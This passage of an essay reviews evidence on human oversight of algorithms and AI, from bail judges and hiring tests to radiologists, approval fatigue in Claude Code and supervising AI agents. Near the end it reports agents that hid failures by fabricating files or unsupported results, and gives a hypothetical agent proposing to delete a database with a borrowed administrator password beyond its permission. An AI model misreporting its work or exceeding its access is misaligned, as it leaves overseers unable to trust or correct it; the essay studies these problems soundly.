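The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. If the tool flagged a call as very high risk, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of flagged calls overall and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The lower rate for mistaken flags may reflect good judgment, but a later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found only 41 such flags. It also found some signs of automation bias, meaning that staff tended to investigate because of the flag.

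People may also correct errors more readily in one direction than the other. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and others of Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence for a violent offence was mistakenly too short, but tended to discount the recommendation when it was mistakenly too long.

### Trials in child protection

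Two recent randomised trials tested what happens when child-protection staff receive a score but keep the final decision. The first, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), covered 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years.

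Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores, so they seem to have chosen better among the families they could visit.

Judging from their notes, the teams appear to have talked more about the family's structure and what had changed since earlier reports when they had the score. The score may have saved them time searching the family's history, leaving more time to consider the new allegation.

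The team also has good reason not to follow such a score mechanically, because it predicts how much danger a child is in, and the team has to decide where a visit would do the most good. A family with a long history might score high but gain little from another visit, while a violent new partner in a family with no history could make a visit urgent despite a low score.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. Their estimate is the best evidence from either trial that people can help by departing from a score, but it is less certain than the randomised result.

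In the second trial, people gained from a score by following it more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

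Both trials randomised access to the score but not the power to override it. The second trial could have had good results even if supervisors were usually wrong to override the score, as long as the score improved their other decisions enough to outweigh those errors.

Ignoring a score is also different from disagreeing with it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. Counting every departure from a middling score as an override would therefore include many cases in which nobody had seriously considered the score.

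### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Like the bail judges, employers rarely learn how the people they turn down would have done. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an available applicant to hire one with a lower rating.

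The measure of success was how long the new workers stayed, which matters in jobs that people often leave within months. Introducing the test increased their length of stay by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions because they knew something useful about an applicant, their workers should have stayed longer.

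Some higher-rated applicants whom managers had passed over later got a job at the same place, so it was possible to see how they did, which is rare for rejected applicants. They tended to stay longer than the lower-rated applicants whom the managers had preferred.

These are averages, so they do not show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes one exception a year for an excellent reason would look almost the same in the data as one who always follows the test, so the study is better evidence against frequent exceptions than against rare ones.

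### Planners who adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasts avoid most of the measurement problem. A company can keep both the computer's forecast and the planner's adjusted one, wait for the sales figures, and see which was closer. The comparison is imperfect because a low forecast can leave shelves empty and reduce sales.

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies (*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, 2009). On average, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. Planners who adjusted upwards were also more often wrong about the direction, which the researchers saw as a sign of optimism.

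The success of large adjustments is more impressive than it may seem, because they are less likely than small ones to improve a forecast by luck. Raising a forecast improves it only if sales exceed the original forecast by more than half the increase. Suppose the computer forecasts 100 units, and actual sales vary around this in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A planner who knows nothing extra and raises the forecast to 102 will improve it 48% of the time, because sales only have to exceed 101. Raising it to 140 will improve it only 16% of the time, because sales have to exceed 120.

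Planners who make large changes and usually improve the forecast must therefore have information that the forecast lacks. This is probably because a large change needs a reason, such as a planned promotion or the loss of a major customer, while a planner can make a small change just because a number looks slightly low. Cutting a forecast may also take firmer evidence than raising it, since few people in a company want to hear that sales will fall.

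### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment, published in 2020, at a retailer of replacement car parts where merchants could override a data-driven tool that decided what to stock. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

Contrary to the average result, the merchants' overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing. This makes sense if the tool relies on past sales, because a product whose sales have just started to grow has little history, and a merchant may know why customers have started asking for it.

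Overrides can also help when a tool leaves out part of the goal. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by van Donselaar and others of store managers who changed the orders an automatic system recommended. The managers considered the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that a fuller shelf might bring. The system's recommendations included neither factor, so judging the managers' changes only by the system's own target would have made some sensible ones look like errors.

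### Which overrides tended to help

Overrides have no single success rate across these settings. *Man and machine* finds only limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions, and the evidence from the other fields also has gaps. A few features seem to be associated with useful overrides, though some have much more support than others.

The best-supported feature of good overrides is that the person knows a specific, relevant fact that the system lacks or has wrong. The hotline staff could see the correct family history when the score relied on zeros. The better bail judges gained something from information outside the algorithm, and the merchants did best with products that had little sales history. In each case, however, researchers mostly inferred the useful fact from what people could have known, which is weaker evidence than a record of why people made each override and whether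 it proved correct.

As in the comparisons of clinicians with formulas, extra information alone was not enough to make overrides good. Hiring managers could meet the applicants, and the weaker bail judges read the same reports as the better ones. It probably helped the hotline staff that their extra information was directly relevant to the question and that they could check it. The judges could also see when a telephone number was missing, which the algorithm did not use, but this was little help in predicting whether someone would commit a crime.

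The evidence that large changes do better than small ones, and downward changes better than upward ones, comes only from the forecasting study. Neither finding transfers easily to a yes-or-no decision. A judge who releases someone with the highest risk score has departed far from the algorithm, but the bail study does not show that such departures were especially successful. The lesson for other settings may be that an overseer should have a reason strong enough to justify a large change, since making a change larger will not make it more accurate.

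A person's past results also help predict their later ones, though the evidence for this comes only from the bail study. The number of overrides is a less reliable guide to who overrides well. Hiring managers who made more exceptions got worse results, but the better and weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. An organisation that identifies poor overseers by counting overrides could therefore pick the wrong people.

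Judging individuals by their results takes a lot of data. The bail judges each had about 610 cases and released roughly 500 of the defendants. If the true misconduct rate is 15%, chance alone can easily move the rate among 500 people by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. A nurse who holds two discharges a month against the software's advice would take about 20 years to reach 500 cases.

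## Why overseers accept errors they could have caught

The bail judges and hiring managers mostly went wrong by overriding an algorithm too readily. When researchers deliberately give experts wrong advice, the experts often make the opposite mistake and accept answers they would probably have rejected on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

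Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The right suggestions may have helped, so accuracy without the AI could have been below 80%. The AI was also wrong on 30% of the mammograms, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy such a system. Even so, when the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not.

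### How a suggested answer takes hold

The term "automation bias" names this pattern without explaining it. Sometimes people defer because they believe the system knows better. That belief is often true, and the radiologists had some reason to hold it after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

Anchoring can produce the same result without any such belief. People who start from a suggested answer and adjust it tend to stop too soon. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers who read that a colleague had given the 5 chose marks that were, on average, 1.4 points from the fair one when the 5 was too low and 1.9 points from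 it when the 5 was too high. But every teacher saw the 5 before marking, so ordinary strictness or generosity may account for part of these gaps.

Overseers can also stop looking for evidence once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

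These causes call for different remedies. Someone who searched too little needs more time to check, while someone who anchored on the system's suggestion needs to see it later. Neither change will help much when a person has looked carefully and disagrees with the system, but defers because they think it is usually right.

Overseers often lack time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or a high workload. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, and that clinicians may achieve this by reviewing the AI's outputs less carefully.

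Haste and over-reliance on AI are among the suspected causes, still disputed, of a school bombing in the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

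Training in AI literacy does not reliably protect people from accepting AI errors. Patel, in the healthcare newsletter *AI-Rx*, describes a trial in which physicians with this training diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The group whose suggestions were free of errors scored 84.9%, while the group whose suggestions had planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, they lowered scores there by about 23 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show how the physicians would have done alone, although Patel presents the gap as the effect of using AI.

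Overseers may keep accepting an AI's errors even when they can see the outcomes. Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which doctors kept following an AI's wrong classifications even though their patients' results contradicted the AI. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, and the doctors did not notice. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned much more from feedback, but they saw the correct answer to each question, while the doctors had to infer it from which patients recovered.

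### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because they are usually rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and have had trouble reducing it. *The message matters* gives the effect as one reason radiologists miss an estimated 20% to 40% of breast cancers at a first screening.

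Part of this effect may be sensible. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses it as a shift in criterion, meaning a change in how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. Under the rule for a single override, an overseer also needs stronger evidence of an error when errors are rarer, but a missed cancer is so much worse than a needless second look that radiologists should still act on fairly weak evidence. The rarity of errors does not justify looking less carefully unless the time saved is worth more than the errors missed.

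The earlier calculations assumed that an overseer catches 60% of a system's errors, however many the system makes. If that share falls as errors become rarer, a better system brings less benefit than expected, and a slightly better one might bring none. The table shows this with invented figures.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share the overseer catches | Errors that get through |
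|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 8% | 80 | 45% | 44 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 |

A large improvement in the system still leaves far fewer errors at the end, even though the overseer catches only half as large a share of them. The small improvement, from 10% to 8%, leaves more errors. For that to happen, the share of errors the overseer catches would have to fall much more steeply than in the study by Wolfe and colleagues, where the share of targets people found fell by only a quarter while targets became 50 times rarer.

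Adding reviewers does not remove the problem, because they all tend to miss more when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling images missed targets more often when targets were rarer, even after the researchers pooled several people's judgments. Pooling usually reduced misses, but not where individuals missed more than half. If three reviewers err independently, a majority vote misses about 10% of errors when each reviewer misses 20%, but 57% when each misses 55%.

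Seeing the system fail can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that was not obvious. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, so this is only weak evidence that a single correct result can undo the effect of seeing a failure. Participants also often felt very confident after missing a defect.

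### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what doctors do when a good system breaks down. They recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its verdicts so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

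The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so 58% accuracy means they accepted 42% of its advice. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

In the first block, the physicians overrode the AI too often. They scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. When the AI failed, the same physicians overrode it too rarely.

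Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers expected this requirement, a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help, but this group scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The published figures imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 12.5-point gap, so committing first may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

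The physicians' first answers in this group were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so loss of skill was not the cause. But their confidence in those answers fell, and faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

For a single recording, that doubt was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of recordings and believes the AI is right on 96%. When they disagree, the odds are 8 to 1 that the AI is right (24 to 1 divided by 3 to 1). But if both figures were correct and the errors independent, they would disagree on only about three recordings in ten (27%). When the AI is always wrong, they disagree whenever the doctor is right, which is seven or eight times in ten. At a 27% rate, seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would occur by chance less than 1% of the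 time, so a doctor who sees that many should conclude that something has changed. An unaided doctor still could not be sure whether the AI had got worse or the recordings had got harder, but could stop and ask.

The trial has limits. Real systems seldom go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a more gradual decline might be even harder to notice. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed, although it did not make the unaided answers worse. The physicians could not examine the patient, and doing so might have given them a reason to doubt the AI.

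### What committing to an answer first can do

Earlier results for cognitive forcing were more favourable. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that Schlicker and colleagues cite, concluded that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues also cite 2025 work by de Jong and others that reached a similar conclusion using partial explanations. Shi and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, since raters who saw the model's suggestion first did worse on the questions the model got wrong.

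Some of the difference may come from what researchers measure, since people who accept less wrong advice may also reject more right advice. The cause of the errors may matter more. Answering first makes people examine the evidence and form their own expectation, which should make them less likely to anchor on the AI's answer or stop searching too early. But they can still change a right answer because they think the AI knows better, as the heart-sound physicians apparently did.

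In the three blocks where the AI performed badly, the physicians' first, unaided answers were more accurate than their final ones. A hospital that compared those first answers with the AI's verdicts across all 24 physicians would also have seen disagreement rise sharply. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, with tools that track many cases, may be better able to detect a malfunction than a physician treating one patient at a time.

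### How radiologists combine two readings

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's opinion too little weight overall, but still sometimes made errors by following it. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists could see the patient's clinical history and whether they could see the AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

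Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which suggests that they had useful information the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's estimate moved their estimates 18% closer to it but did not improve their accuracy on average. They also took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the AI's estimate, so cutting the search short to save effort can't be the whole explanation for errors with AI help.

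The average concealed gains and losses. The AI's estimate helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves and harmed those who had been confident, and right, that nothing was wrong. A person who used free information correctly would not do worse on average for having it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They described each radiologist's final estimate as

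odds with AI help = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate)^b

Under Bayes' rule, d, the weight on the radiologist's own judgment, and b, the weight on the AI's estimate, should both be 1. In the best-fitting model, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26. If a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not, and the AI's estimate is ten times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, the probability of disease should rise to 91%. With b at 0.26, the radiologist treats the ratio of 10 as if it were 1.8 and raises the probability to about 65%.

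This caution alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because the radiologists would still adjust their assessments in the right direction. The harm came from correlation neglect, meaning the radiologists did not account for the AI's assessment being based on the same X-ray as their own.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that estimate suggests a higher risk than average. But the radiologist has already seen a faint shadow and put the chance at 50%. Among patients with such a shadow, the AI usually gives 60% to those who have the disease and 30% to those who don't. Its 30% is therefore evidence against the disease, and the radiologist should lower their own estimate. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow will raise it instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that,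 in 22.5% of assessments, accounting for this overlap and ignoring it would move the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's answer. If missing a disease were serious enough, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases. The study used the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer, and the AI was an image classifier from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

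Some evidence suggests a similar problem with language models. Xu and colleagues looked at 122 questions on which their model had little confidence, and it was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right and made no clear difference where it was wrong. On these questions, people who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. An overseer who could see that the model was unsure would have had good reason to rely on it less.

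These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while those in the mammogram study gave it far too much. The two results are compatible if people give advice about the same weight regardless of its quality, as the forecasters in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments tended to do.

### When a person and an AI do better together

Whether a person adds anything to an AI's answer depends heavily on which of them is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

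Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores sets the standard slightly too high, because which one scores higher is partly luck, but this could hardly explain such a large difference between the two situations.

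In one of the experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time about whether hotel reviews were fake, and people were right 55% of the time. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. If their errors were independent, the people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, while always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of them correctly. In a bird-identification task with the same design, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%.

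Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are worse at the task than the AI are wrong in most disagreements with it, so they have to be more selective about overriding it to avoid doing harm. An experienced nurse and a lay person may therefore need opposite advice about the same software.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of 420 papers on generative AI, found that human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers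 and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the radiology study's case for separating their work. Other features of those experiments may explain this result. It can also be useful to combine human and AI opinions instead of choosing between them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that collective decisions by several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and models made different mistakes. That study used only written cases.

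### Distrust and needless overrides

Some experts also reject an AI's correct answers. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases on their own and only slightly fewer with the AI's help. Most of their mistakes were on cases without a large pressure difference across the valve, which is one of the usual signs, and these mistakes persisted even when the AI flagged the cases correctly. The paper suggests that the cardiologists may not have trusted the AI's reasoning. Accepting every flag would have caused some false alarms, because the AI also flagged some moderate cases.

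Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a better algorithm. The kind of mistake people see seems to matter as well as the number. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. That inference works well for human colleagues, since someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do harder ones, but it is less safe for an AI, because different things may be difficult for it. An overseer who sees a language model miscount the letters in a word learns little about how well it can find a fault in a program.

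The Greek teachers show that people can distrust AI and still defer to it. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. Yet when the mark of 5 was too low, they corrected it less if they read that it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The remaining gap from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label after statistical adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, and 14% larger in the plain averages. When the 5 was too high, the label made no clear difference.

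Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether it was harsh or lenient, and they gave those ratings only after marking the exercise. The experiment also cannot show how often distrust leads to needless overrides, because every suggested mark was wrong, and measuring that would require some correct ones.

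About three in four of the teachers whose comments expressed reservations about AI grading raised moral concerns, mainly that the AI could not consider a student's circumstances, such as illness or a difficult home life. These teachers want a mark to reflect more than the number of right answers, so an AI that counted them perfectly would still not meet their objection.

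## Overseeing AI agents that exceed the overseer's ability

The Greek teachers each had one mark to review and a list of the right answers to check it against. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by running code or sending messages. Its overseer may have hundreds of actions to review and little to go on except the agent's own report of what it did. The agent may also be better at the work than the overseer.

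METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

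A 27-hour horizon also means that the model fails at half the tasks of that length, and the figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

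Work inside a company is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Overseers who want to know how often an agent is wrong should therefore count its errors on their own tasks.

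Agents also produce more work than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Over a long task, small error rates add up. If an agent takes 200 actions per task and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one error. An overseer who flags 60% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones will raise about ten false alarms per task and catch about one error every eight tasks. If the same overseer could judge the finished work with the same accuracy, an alarm about it would be right 73% of the time.

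There is good reason to judge an agent's results instead of its steps, but some steps do damage before there is a result to judge. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that agents act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow. They give altered data and deleted files as examples.

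An agent's own account of its work may not reveal its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results. It also cites a study of experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user to approve an action before taking it. People who receive a lot of these requests tend to stop paying attention to what they are approving, which developers and researchers call approval fatigue.

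Mitchell and colleagues argue that users will find it hard to keep judging an agent's requests properly, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users are trying to get a job done while also guarding against the agent's mistakes. To judge a request, they would have to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the action might cause. Requests arrive faster than anyone can do this, and nearly all are harmless, so users learn to approve them without checking. They also lose practice, because the agent does the work that used to keep their skills fresh.

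They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and its errors become harder to notice.

The feedback loop is a prediction that nobody has yet measured. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The evidence that people stop reading the requests is much stronger.

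Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users approved 93% of its permission requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026), and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. To test whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic arranged a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

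The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands, but ordinary users reject 3% of all requests. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, they were nearly 6 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one early on, but less than twice as likely later. A refusal late in a long session would then be very weak evidence that the command was dangerous.

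An automated check that Anthropic built to replace these requests blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their refusals to the check's would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the check still missed 11%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product and wanted to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have harmed them. People might be more careful with their own work, though the decline over a session would probably still occur.

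One reply to the pessimists is that people can review well if they review less often. The same Claude Code users who reject 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to do, and users see far fewer plans than commands. The higher rejection rate shows that users are paying attention, but not that their rejections are right, since some may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

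*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) formalizes the argument by treating attention as a limited budget. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, and shows that asking more often can make the outcome less safe. The safest policy sends fewer requests than the maximum.

Suppose an automated filter sent a reviewer 89% of dangerous commands and very little else, and the reviewer stayed as alert as the testers were early in the trial. As a rough estimate from the trial's figures, the reviewer would then stop about 15% of dangerous commands, which is three times the share that tired testers stopped but still poor. Reviewers might do better if they knew that a filter had flagged each request, because a flagged command is much more likely to be dangerous, so even slight doubt would justify refusing it.

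Experienced users of AI agents seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The figures don't show how many of their interruptions were justified.

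Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since their own proposals include reserving approvals for actions with serious consequences and letting users review related changes together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of current oversight. The alternatives it lists include reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

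### What an overseer can still judge

Suppose that in early December the manager of a retailer's software team asks an agent to reduce the company's cloud computing bill. After several hours the agent proposes deleting a database called "returns_old". It reports that no program has read the database in the last 90 days, that nothing in the company's code refers to it, and that storing it costs $400 a month. The manager could not have done this analysis and does not recognise some of the tools the agent used.

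The manager knows that the accountants open that database every January to answer questions from the auditors. A search of the last 90 days could not have found this. The agent's report is accurate, but its proposal is wrong because the agent doesn't know this local fact.

The manager can also judge whether the agent has permission. The agent can delete databases only because a colleague lent it an administrator's password for a different job. And the manager knows that "reduce the bill" was meant to include switching off idle machines, but not destroying records.

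Even if nobody needed the data for the audit, deleting it would erase the history of customers' refunds. Whether saving $400 a month justifies that loss depends on what the company owes its customers, and technical skill does not settle that question. The manager is responsible for the decision and has at least as good a claim to make it as the agent does.

The manager's objection is much weaker if they know nothing about the audit and object only because the agent's way of searching the code looks odd. The agent is better at searching code than the manager, so it is probably right when they disagree about the method. The manager's doubt justifies asking for a test of the agent's method, but not replacing it with the one they learned ten years ago.

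The manager can have good reason to wait even without any suspicion. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time when it calls a database unused, and losing a database the company needs would cost $200,000. Deleting the database now has an expected cost of 1% of that, or $2,000, while waiting a week to ask other departments costs about $90 in storage. The delay is worthwhile unless the agent is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

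What overseers can and cannot judge will change. An agent that could read the accountants' email might have learned of the audit on its own. Permissions are easy to write down, so software can check many of them. The manager's advantage in knowing what they asked for should last longer, although people often discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike.

Overseers may also hand over decisions that they are able to make themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial from October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis required four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. For each one, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

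The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's leanings alone predicted 82% of their final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. More than half the analysts felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

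Both options were defensible, so none of these choices was an error. The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, which is a reasonable basis for agreeing. But if an agent was consistently biased in the wrong direction, requiring approval from experts like these would seldom have corrected it.

### Where a direct check can replace plausibility

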